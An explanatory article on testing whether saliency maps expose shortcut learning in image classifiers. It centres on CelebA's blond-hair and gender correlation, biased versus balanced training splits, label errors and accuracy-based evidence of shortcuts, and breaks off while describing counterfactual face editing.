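# Can saliency maps show that an image classifier relies on a shortcut? Tests on CelebA and other attribute-biased data

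## What is a shortcut in a face classifier, and why look for it with heatmaps?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns labels to pictures. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and it may learn to use a cue they didn't intend. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a program that detects grass will do well at finding cows but will miss a cow on a beach. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. A popular way to look for shortcuts is with a saliency map, or heatmap, which marks the places in a picture that influenced the classifier's output.

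To test whether heatmaps can reveal a shortcut, researchers need a classifier whose likely shortcut they already know. They usually use a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. Few of the men in CelebA are blond, so a beard is fairly good evidence that the hair is not blond. A network could learn to rely on such signs as well as, or instead of, hair colour.

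### CelebA and the blond-hair task

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* as a dataset for programs that describe faces. The download page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, all taken from the internet and available only for non-commercial research. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one of the main heatmap studies of CelebA, misprints the number of images as 2,022,599. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels. Some, such as eyeglasses and blond hair, concern a particular part of the face, while others, such as "Young" and "Male", concern the whole face.

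A professional labelling company supplied CelebA's labels. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, found no published account of the company's method, so they measured how repeatable such judgements are. Two annotators independently labelled the same 1,000 CelebA images and disagreed about blond hair on 101 of them and about Male on 23. CelebA also contains many duplicates. In 5,068 pairs showing the same picture of the same face, the original labels contradict each other on blond hair 112 times and on Male 12 times. The blond hair label is thus less consistent than the Male label, which is what papers on CelebA mean by gender. But as Serianni and colleagues acknowledge, the Male label forces people's presentation into two categories, by a standard that nobody has documented.

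In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used blond hair as the target attribute, the label that the classifier learns to predict, and Male as the protected attribute, the correlated label that it should not use. This pair then became standard. The two yes-or-no labels divide the photographs into four groups: blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men. Blond men are by far the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

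Errors on so small a group have little effect on ordinary training. Training adjusts the network step by step to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the correct labels, averaged over all the training images. Blond men make up less than 1% of those images, so a classifier that got every blond man wrong and everybody else right would still be more than 99% accurate. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason a network that minimises average error may come to rely on gender when it predicts hair colour.

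Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever of the four groups the model does worst, reveals the problem even when that group is small. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, in the ordinary way, and it reached 94.8% average accuracy on new photographs but 41.1% in its worst group. It had been almost perfect in every group on the training photographs, so what it learned from the rare cases did not carry over to new ones.

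In a further experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained the network to minimise the loss on the worst group and penalised large weights much more strongly. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell only to 93.5%. The photographs evidently contain enough information to classify most of the worst group correctly, and label noise cannot explain most of the original failure.

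### What makes a cue a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the target in the training data, is not what the task is about, and fails when the correlation changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts in much the same way, by sorting the rules that a classifier might follow. Many rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. A shortcut rule works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule would still work.

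In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. People would call shape the right answer, but nothing in the training pictures favours it over position. Testing the network on new pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which rule it has learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had learned position.

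The blond-hair case has the same structure, but the cue is less clear-cut. The network receives pixels and never the Male label, so it can use gender only through visible features that correlate with the label, and there are many of these across the face. Serianni and colleagues describe the suspected fault as the use of gendered parts of the face in addition to the hair, so reliance on the shortcut is a matter of degree.

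### Correlation, encoding and use

People who say that a classifier "has a gender bias" may mean that its training data contain a correlation between gender and the label, that the network encodes gender, or that the network uses gender to decide. Only the third is reliance on a shortcut, and evidence of the first two does not establish it.

Counting labels is enough to show a correlation. The correlation creates what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut opportunity, but whether a network learns the shortcut depends on more than the data. In the stars-and-moons network, every unit was connected to every pixel. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, so it could not have learned to use position as a shortcut from those same pictures.

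A network encodes a protected attribute if one can read the attribute off its internal activity. This is common, even in networks that were not trained to predict the attribute. Liu and colleagues trained a network only to tell individual people apart, without attribute labels, and found internal units that responded to gender and to race. A network can encode an attribute without using it for a given decision.

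Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compared what a classifier encodes with how it behaves. They trained blond-hair classifiers on a biased split, with only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women among 10,000 images, and on a roughly balanced split. They then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender from the activity of the network's next-to-last layer. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen man above a randomly chosen woman, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. For the ResNet-50, the AUC was 0.982 after biased training and 0.972 after balanced training. For a second type of network, it was 0.944 and 0.942. The probes predicted gender almost equally well after either kind of training, even though the balanced models had much higher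 worst-group accuracy, so a probe of this kind is a poor detector of shortcuts.

Saying that a classifier uses gender to detect blond hair is a causal claim. It means that the output would change if the signs of gender changed and the hair stayed the same. Low worst-group accuracy is evidence for this, but not proof. Serianni and colleagues explain why with Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A classifier that does badly on landbirds over water may be relying on the whole background or on an object in it, such as a boat. Or it may be relying on the bird, as it should, and failing because the birds over water are in flight and look smaller. Similarly, if blond men have shorter hair than blond women, a network that relies only on hair could still do worse on the men because it has seen few examples of short blond hair.

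### What a heatmap adds

Accuracy cannot separate these explanations, because it measures only whether the answers were right. A heatmap scores each location in one image for its influence on one output, such as the output for "blond", and is usually shown as a colour overlay with warm colours where the influence was strong. Heatmaps for the same output can differ between images. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) show a ship classifier that relied on the wheelhouse in some pictures and on the sails or the bow in others. They also point out that a full explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, which no method at the time did. A heatmap shows only which places in the image influenced the output.

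The location of the highlighted regions may be enough to show whether a blond-hair classifier relies on gender, since hair occupies a definite part of the picture. Liu and colleagues had already found that the regions that mattered for the CelebA labels "Straight Hair" and "Wearing Necklace" were each confined to one area, while those for "Male" were spread across the face. A blond-hair classifier that relies on gender should therefore have heatmaps that extend beyond the hair to the eyes, nose and mouth. Location can't fully separate hair color from gender, because hair length and style also indicate gender.

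### The early examples

The use of heatmaps and similar explanations to expose shortcuts goes back to a few memorable cases. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing explanations that marked the influential parts of each picture, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students never saw a sound classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how many of them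 would have found fault with a good one.

A case much closer to CelebA appears in *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the heatmap method that most of the later CelebA studies use. The researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the same source but reached 82% on the test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, which reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps raised the suspicion of a shortcut, but most of the confirming evidence came from the pattern of errors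 and the improvement after rebalancing.

The best-known example is named after Clever Hans, a horse that around 1900 seemed able to count. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse was responding to its questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when it did not see a face. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar case when they compared two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. The heatmaps of one, a deep neural network, centred on the horse and rider, while those of the other, an older kind of classifier, centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the competition's organisers and participants had overlooked the tags for years.

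Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than a heatmap alone because they show that the cue changes the output. The neural network used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the pictures. People inspecting its heatmaps by eye had missed this, and the researchers noticed it only when they used software to sort the heatmaps into clusters.

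### From examples to a test

Successes like these are weak evidence of how often heatmaps work, because nobody writes up the shortcuts they failed to notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, contrasted the early demonstrations with studies in which practitioners struggled to find shortcuts using the same tools. They argued for controlled comparisons of models verified to rely on a cue with models verified not to. Their cues included a hospital tag that they could paste onto any X-ray to see whether the prediction changed.

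Researchers can't add gender to a face that cleanly, so the CelebA studies control the training data instead. In Achara and colleagues' design, the audited model learns to recognize blond hair from a biased split, and a reference model learns the same task from a balanced one. Both then classify the same test photographs, which include equal numbers of men and women in each hair class. If the audited model's worst-group accuracy is much lower than the reference model's, that indicates, even without a heatmap, that the biased data changed what the network learned.

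The next step is to compare the heatmaps. If the audited model relies on gender, its heatmaps should put less weight on the hair than the reference model's do, and more on the regions that distinguish men from women. To find those regions, Achara and colleagues train a third network to classify gender on the balanced photographs and compute its heatmaps as well. The heatmaps miss the shortcut if they stay the same when the audited and reference models behave differently, and they give a false alarm if they shift towards the face when the two models behave alike. Achara and colleagues assume only that balanced data made the reference model less likely to rely on the shortcut, not that the model is free of it.

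## How are biased and balanced training sets built from CelebA?

The audited model and the reference model are trained on different selections of the same photographs. Researchers choose how many images of each group to include, without editing them, and this determines how well gender predicts hair colour in each training set. Choosing these numbers is difficult mainly because CelebA has so few blond men.

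### The natural counts

CelebA comes with an official division into training images, validation images (for decisions during training, such as when to stop) and test images. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on making classifiers less dependent on shortcuts, gives the number of images in each group:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
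| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. Of the blond people, 94% are women, but only 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A male face is therefore strong evidence against blond hair, while a female face is weak evidence either way.

Gender alone is a poor predictor of blond hair in these images. Labeling every woman blond and every man non-blond would be correct for 55% of the training set, while labeling everyone non-blond would be correct for 85%. A network trained on the natural data can gain from gender only by combining it with other evidence, for instance by requiring clearer signs of blond hair to label a man blond than to label a woman blond.

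### The phi coefficient

To compare training sets, researchers need one number for the strength of the correlation. The usual choice is the phi coefficient, which Serianni and colleagues call the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *a* be the number of blond men, *b* the number of blond women, *c* the number of non-blond men and *d* the number of non-blond women. Then:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

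Phi is 0 when the share of men is the same among blond and non-blond people. It is −1 when every blond person is a woman and every non-blond person is a man, and +1 in the reverse case.

In the official training set, phi is −0.31, close to the strongest negative correlation possible with its proportions of blond people and men. Blond people are a small minority of the set, which limits how negative phi can be. Even if none of the men were blond and the total numbers of blond people and men stayed the same, phi would be only −0.36.

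Phi also depends on the share of blond people in the set. Suppose a researcher discards non-blond images at random until there are as many blond as non-blond ones. The share of men in each hair class stays the same, but phi moves from −0.31 to −0.48. Phi values are therefore comparable only between sets with similar class shares. This kind of balancing also doesn't remove the shortage of blond men. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on training classifiers to resist misleading correlations, notes that blond men remain a clear minority in the class-balanced version of CelebA it uses.

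### Recipes for a biased set

The simplest method is to use the official training set as it is, as Sagawa and colleagues did, and Bao and Barzilay (2022) in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*. The set is large and its bias is real, but researchers can't control the strength of the correlation and have no second set for comparison.

Most controlled studies undersample, discarding images from some groups until the remaining counts give the desired correlation. Achara and colleagues used an extreme version of this in their December 2025 study, whose method they call OSCAR. Their biased split has 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men, 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. The last two groups are the discordant images, which break the correlation. When each discordant group has *m* images and each of the other two has *M*, phi reduces to (*m* − *M*)/(*m* + *M*). Here that is −4,950/5,000,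 or −0.99.

The researchers then raised the number of discordant images to 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 per group and kept the total at 10,000. This changed phi to −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. *HSFM* uses a similar set with 5,000 images in each large group and 100 in each small one. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy a classifier would reach on its training images by labeling every woman blond and every man non-blond.

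| Training set | Blond women | Non-blond men | Blond men | Non-blond women | Phi | Gender alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 22,880 | 66,874 | 1,387 | 71,629 | −0.31 | 55% |
| *HSFM*, biased | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | −0.96 | 98% |
| Achara and colleagues, biased | 4,975 | 4,975 | 25 | 25 | −0.99 | 99.5% |
| 500 discordant per group | 4,500 | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | −0.8 | 90% |
| 1,000 discordant per group | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −0.6 | 80% |
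| 1,500 discordant per group | 3,500 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | −0.4 | 70% |
| 2,000 discordant per group | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | −0.2 | 60% |
| Achara and colleagues, "balanced" | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,374 | 2,500 | −0.15 | 56% |

The constructed sets differ from the natural one in which groups are rare, as well as in how strong the bias is. Non-blond women are the largest group in the official training set, which contains tens of thousands of them. In the extreme split they are as rare as blond men, so a network can reach 99.5% accuracy without using hair colour. Exposing the shortcut in a model trained on that split is an easier test for a heatmap method than exposing it in a model trained on the original CelebA.

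The training set must still include a few discordant images. Without them, phi would be −1, "blond" and "not male" would be the same label, and no training example would distinguish one task from the other.

Serianni and colleagues wanted more gradual steps, so they used a numerical optimiser to choose the group sizes. They worked with CelebAMask-HQ, a subset of 30,000 CelebA photographs that comes with outlines of the hair, nose and other parts. For each target value of phi between −0.5 and −0.1, the optimiser searched for four group sizes that produce it and are as close as possible to the original sizes, with no group exceeding the images available. They then repeated the search with a cap on the total, so that every set was the same size as the smallest.

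This recipe discards fewer images than equal groups would require and stays close to CelebA's actual correlation. But it fixes only phi and the total, so the share of blond people can vary from one set to the next. Because phi depends on that share, part of a change in phi may come from the class balance. The researchers weighted the training loss according to how common each label is, which may offset some of this variation.

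### The test set

A test set that shares the training bias can hide the shortcut, as in the stars-and-moons example. Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018) also point out this danger in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*. Studies therefore usually balance the test set even when the training set is biased. Achara and colleagues' balanced test set has 1,000 images, and that of *HSFM* has 100 from each group.

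Average heatmaps also need a balanced test set. Nearly half of the official test images show non-blond women and fewer than 1% show blond men, so a heatmap averaged over all of them would show almost nothing about how the network treats blond men. But balancing makes the sample small. With 100 images per group, each image accounts for one percentage point of that group's accuracy, and chance alone can easily move the accuracy by several points.

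### Why the balanced set is not quite balanced

Achara and colleagues meant to train their reference model on 2,500 images from each group, but they had only 1,374 training images of blond men. CelebA contains 1,749 such images, and 375 of them went into a test set of 1,000 images and a validation set of 500, each divided equally among the four groups. In the resulting training set, half of the women are blond but only 35% of the men, and phi is about −0.15. That is close to the −0.2 of the last step in the series, so the most mixed audited model and the reference model learned from nearly the same correlation.

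The arithmetic suggests that Achara and colleagues pooled CelebA's official training, validation and test sets and split the images again. If so, photographs of the same person may appear in more than one of the new sets, which the official split prevents. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, and a network that has seen a blond man in training may recognise his hair colour more easily in another picture of him. Achara and colleagues state that no patient appears in two parts of their medical datasets, but they do not say the same of people in CelebA.

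An ideal reference set would match the biased set's size of 10,000 images, be half blond and half male, and have a phi of zero. With only 1,374 blond men available, a set can have any three of these properties but not all four. Taking 1,374 images from each group balances the set but reduces it to 5,496 images. Taking 1,374 blond men, 1,374 blond women and 3,626 people from each non-blond group keeps the size and the equal numbers of men and women, but just over a quarter of the set is blond. Taking 5,000 images from each hair class, with 1,374 men in each, keeps the size and the equal hair classes, but just over a quarter of the set is male. Achara and colleagues' set compromises on all four properties, with 8,874 images, 44% blond people, 44% men and a weak remaining correlation.

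### How set size and class shares spoil a comparison

These compromises matter because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. Bao and Barzilay faced this problem too. Their software searches for a way to divide a dataset so that a classifier trained on one part fails on the other, in the hope that the failure points to a hidden bias. Without constraints, the search can produce useless splits. It can make the training part so small that the classifier learns little, or put nearly all the examples with one label in the training part and nearly all those with the other in the test part. Bao and Barzilay therefore required a training part of adequate size and similar shares of each label in both parts.

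The same two rules apply to splits made by hand. If the biased set were much smaller than the balanced one, or had far fewer blond people, a difference between the two models could come from that. In Achara and colleagues' study, the reference model was trained on 11% fewer images and still did better in its worst group, so the smaller total cannot explain its advantage.

The change in the number of blond men is harder to dismiss, because it rises from 25 in the biased split to 1,374 in the balanced one while the correlation weakens. The reference model may classify blond men better because it relies less on gender, or because it has seen 55 times as many examples of them. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) showed that scarcity alone can make a classifier fail on a group. The experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures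 in 20 broad classes of five kinds each. The researchers removed most of the training images of one kind from each class, such as the beavers from "aquatic mammals", without adding a misleading cue. Software that describes a classifier's typical errors then ranked the depleted kind first in 80% of the classes.

Holding the total fixed makes this confusion unavoidable, because each added image that breaks the correlation replaces one that fits it. A study could instead keep 500 blond men and 500 non-blond women in both sets and vary only the numbers of blond women and non-blond men. Phi would be −0.8 with 4,500 images in each of those two groups and 0 with 500 in each, but the balanced set would then have 2,000 images and the biased set 10,000. No single comparison separates the effects of scarcity, correlation and size, so a careful study needs more than one.

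### Which pair of attributes?

Researchers have also used attribute pairs other than blond hair and gender. The location of the evidence for each attribute varies between pairs, and it determines how much even a perfect saliency map could reveal.

The easiest case is a pair of attributes that appear in different parts of the image. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, trained networks to recognise smiling and made neckties the misleading cue. They undersampled combinations of the two labels to reach chosen values of the correlation coefficient phi, kept the same correlation for training and for later attempts to remove the bias, and balanced the test set. A tie hangs below the face, away from the smile, so the researchers could draw a rectangle around the tie and measure how much of the heatmap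 fell inside.

Even this pair is partly confounded with gender. Sztukiewicz and colleagues note that neckties in CelebA correlate strongly with the Male label, so making ties predict smiling will tend to make other male features predict it too, unless gender is balanced separately. A network could then learn to predict smiling from a beard or a jawline, which the rectangle around the tie doesn't cover.

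Lipstick and gender overlap heavily. Serianni and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.88 between a network's predictions of the two, compared with 0.34 for blond hair and gender. The mouth helps to distinguish men from women, so a heatmap centred there could mean that a classifier is detecting lipstick or that it is relying on gender. When Zhang and colleagues covered the mouth or pasted in a different one, a lipstick classifier's score hardly changed, which shows that it was inferring lipstick largely from the rest of the face.

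Jain and colleagues built a training set in which being old correlates with being male (phi = 0.6), using 24,812 old men, 24,812 young women, 6,203 old women and 6,203 young men. They balanced the validation set, with 1,795 images per group, but tested on the official test images. Their method did not use heatmaps, which would have helped little because the evidence for age and gender is spread over the whole face. Skin, hairline and jaw can all indicate both, so no region contains evidence of the shortcut alone.

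Blond hair and gender fall between these cases: weight on the face is suspicious, but weight on the hair fits either explanation.

Researchers also need pairs of attributes that should be unrelated, to check for false alarms. Zhang and colleagues use smiling and black hair, reasoning that a sound network should judge smiling from the mouth and hair color from the hair.

### Errors in the labels

Every count so far assumes that CelebA's labels are correct, but Wu and colleagues found inconsistencies in them. They counted how often duplicate pictures had contradictory labels. Rare labels produce few contradictions even when assigned at random, because both pictures usually get a "no". The researchers therefore divided each count by the number expected from random labelling at the same frequency. A score of 0 means no contradictions, and 1 means the labels are no better than random.

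| Label | Annotators disagree (of 1,000) | Duplicates contradict (of 5,068) | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Wearing lipstick | 133 | 159 | 0.063 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.077 |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| Wearing necktie | 27 | 140 | 0.152 |
| Wavy hair | 299 | 441 | 0.194 |

Serianni and colleagues use wavy hair as a comparison for blond hair. They acknowledge that the inconsistent labels for wavy hair might be one reason the heatmaps for the two attributes differ.

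CelebA's "yes" labels for necktie are often wrong, even though people tend to agree on whether an image shows a tie. Wu and colleagues took the 12 labels on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time and checked at least 500 images for each value. The necktie label was wrong for 30% of the images marked "yes" and about 1% of those marked "no". The annotators saw cropped faces, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the original labellers saw whole photographs, in which a tie could be visible below the crop. If a network also receives cropped images, the tie that should mislead it is often missing, and the correlation visible in the images is weaker than the phi calculated from the labels.

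The Male label was much more accurate, with errors in 4.2% of the "yes" labels and 0.2% of the "no" labels. Blond hair did not qualify for the check, so its error rate is unknown. Even a low rate could matter, because a small share of a large group can make up much of a small one. If the labellers wrongly marked 1% of the non-blond men as blond, nearly half of the official training set's 1,387 "blond men" images (about 670) would be mislabelled. The true figure is probably lower, because Sagawa and colleagues' best network recognised most of the blond men in the test set. But the network could also have learned the labellers' mistakes if those mistakes followed a pattern.

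Some labels depend on gender by their nature. *Through a fair looking-glass* (Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2022) follows an earlier scheme that sorts CelebA's attributes into three kinds: those with inconsistent labels, such as wavy hair; those that labellers judged differently for men and women, such as "Young" and "Attractive"; and those that depend little on gender, such as blond hair and smiling. In the paper's training images, 68% of the women and 28% of the men are labelled "Attractive". Undersampling can equalise these rates, but the label would still mean different things for men and women. This is another problem with using age and gender as a test pair, and a reason to prefer blond hair.

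Label errors can also change heatmaps directly. Wu and colleagues corrected the label "Mouth Slightly Open", for which 21% of the "no" labels and 1.6% of the "yes" labels were wrong, and trained the same kinds of network on the old and corrected labels. One network's average heatmap had no visible focus on the mouth with the old labels but centred there with the corrected ones. An auditor who saw only the first heatmap might have suspected a shortcut, when the cause was bad labels. The correction also changed the class balance, raising the share of images labelled open-mouthed from 48% to 63%, but that shift seems unlikely to explain such a large change in the heatmap.

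Identity errors are a smaller concern. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that CelebA lists some different people under one name and some individuals under several. A person listed under several names can appear in both the training and test images, even in the official split. The paper also reports wrong gender and age labels and pictures with several faces.

### What balancing leaves in place

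Balancing equalises only attributes that have labels. Serianni and colleagues cite earlier work that found hidden biases in CelebA related to hair length and the visible area of hair, neither of which is among the 40 labels. Suppose that the blond women in the photographs tend to have longer hair than the other women. A training set with equal numbers in all four groups would still contain that association, because it holds among the women alone. A network could therefore use hair length as a cue to hair colour. Since length also indicates gender, the network might appear to use gender even though gender no longer predicted hair colour.

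Serianni and colleagues suspect a hidden correlate of this kind because changing phi had no clear effect on how similar their blond-hair heatmaps were to those for Male. Undersampling could not have removed the correlate without labels for it.

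## How do we know that a model uses the shortcut before looking at its heatmaps?

Suppose a blond-hair classifier was trained on a heavily biased split, and its heatmaps highlight only the hair. The classifier may use a shortcut that the heatmaps don't show, or it may not use one. We need evidence other than heatmaps to tell which is true. The bias in the training set isn't enough, because classifiers trained on equally biased data can rely on a shortcut to very different degrees.

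Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built two CelebA training sets of 800 images each. In both, 98% of the images in each class had the same value of a misleading cue. The cue was a faint or bold watermark in the set for recognising smiling, and gender in the set for recognising blond hair. On new photographs, the smiling network's accuracy averaged 51.3% over the four combinations of class and cue, about what it would have scored by using the watermark alone. The blond-hair network averaged 72.7%. Delzer and Bender attribute the difference to gender being a complex cue, made up of beards, make-up, chin shape and much else, and therefore harder to exploit than a watermark. However, the networks were also recognising different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cue.

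The choice of target attribute also matters, even though phi stays the same when the target and protected attributes are swapped. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this swap on CelebA in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was 47.2% when it predicted blond hair and 87.2% when it predicted gender.

### Accuracy in each group

The usual evidence that a model relies on a shortcut is its accuracy in each group, measured separately. A hair-colour classifier that used only gender would be right about every blond woman and non-blond man, and wrong about every blond man and non-blond woman. Its worst-group accuracy would be 0%, and its average over the four groups would be 50%. A classifier that ignored gender would do about equally well on men and women with the same hair colour, if their hair was equally easy to judge.

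Networks trained in the ordinary way, to minimise average loss, fall between these extremes:

| Study | Network | Training images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 162,770, official | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| The same, with a strong penalty on large weights | ResNet-50 | 162,770, official | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| The same, stopped early | ResNet-50 | 162,770, official | 94.6% | 25.0% |
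| Li and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Official | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Li and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Official | 96.2% | 39.7% |
| Delzer and Bender | ResNet-18 | 800, biased | 80.3% | 38.2% |
| Achara and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10,000, biased | 68.5% | 20.8% |
| Achara and colleagues | InceptionV3 | 10,000, biased | 70.2% | 17.2% |

The figures from Sagawa and colleagues date from 2019 and those from Li and colleagues from November 2026, so ordinary training still produces the failure. The failure also occurs in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, unlike the convolutional networks in the other rows. The average accuracies from Achara and colleagues are not comparable with the others, because only that study used a balanced test set.

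Small differences in worst-group accuracy can arise by chance because the official test set has only 180 images of blond men. Accuracies of 41.1% and 47.2% correspond to 74 and 85 correctly classified images, and each has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the training recipe. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, it fell from 41.1% to 25.0% while average accuracy hardly changed. An audited model and its reference model should therefore share the same recipe.

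A series of models is more informative than one model's low score. Achara and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose as they replaced training images that fit the correlation with images that did not. We would expect this if the networks were relying less on gender, but they also had more examples of the rare groups to learn from.

### A shortcut or too few examples?

Low accuracy on blond men could simply come from their scarcity in the training set, as the experiment with beavers and other depleted kinds of image suggests. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) lists other causes of unequal accuracy: one group may be harder to classify, have less reliable labels, or have poorer images.

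One way to test the scarcity explanation is to discard images from the larger groups. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on all 162,770 official images did much worse in its worst group than one trained on a subsample. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that simple ways of balancing classes and groups, like this one, can match the specialised methods for raising worst-group accuracy. Cutting every CelebA group to the size of the smallest leaves 5,548 images, about 3% of the total, including all 1,387 blond men. If accuracy on blond men improves without any new examples of them, their small number can't be the whole explanation.

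Deep feature reweighting provides further evidence. This method retrains only a trained network's last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer, on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. Li and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 88.3%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training. The earlier layers must already have contained the information needed to recognise most blond men, but the original last layer used it poorly.

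Balancing also raises the share of blond people in the training images from 15% to 50%, which makes a network more likely to predict "blond" for anybody and could explain part of both improvements. Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3% under deep feature reweighting, as one would expect if the network were now labelling more non-blond people blond. A general tendency to predict "blond" less often would lower accuracy for both blond men and blond women, so the gap between them in the same model is better evidence of a shortcut than accuracy on blond men alone.

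Scarcity probably does matter when the small groups have very few images. Delzer and Bender had only eight training images in each small group. Their blond-hair network classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on new photographs was 38.2% in its worst group. Retraining the last layer on eight images from each group lowered worst-group accuracy to 35.8%. Delzer and Bender suspect that retraining would have worked better with images that the network had not already fitted.

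### Adding the cue and counting the changes

Group accuracy compares different people, who may differ in many ways. A more direct test changes only the cue in an image and checks whether the model's answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues call their measure of this the spurious score. They used X-rays and photographs of dogs, with cues they could add to any picture: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In training, each cue appeared with only one class. The tag, for example, appeared on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

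To calculate the score, the researchers take images without the cue that the model assigns to other classes. They add the cue and count how many images move into the class that it accompanied in training. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for image *x*, and *j* is that class, then:

spurious score = P[*f*(*x* with the cue) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j*]

If 200 X-rays start outside the pre-puberty class and 180 of them move into it when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85 for any of the cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. When a heatmap showed no shortcut, they could then tell whether the model was using one.

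The thresholds leave a wide gap, so the experiment excludes models that rely moderately on a cue. Most blond-hair classifiers probably fall in that gap, since they use hair colour as well as gender. A low score also rules out only reliance on the cues that the researchers tested, so a "normal" X-ray model could still rely on something other than tags, stripes or blur.

### Editing faces

Researchers can't paste gender onto a face as they can paste a hospital tag onto an image, but they can alter the face with a network that generates images. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, did this to test a classifier that recognised smiling in CelebA. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a face that a second network can't tell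 from a real photograph. Another network, the encoder, estimates the code for an existing photograph.

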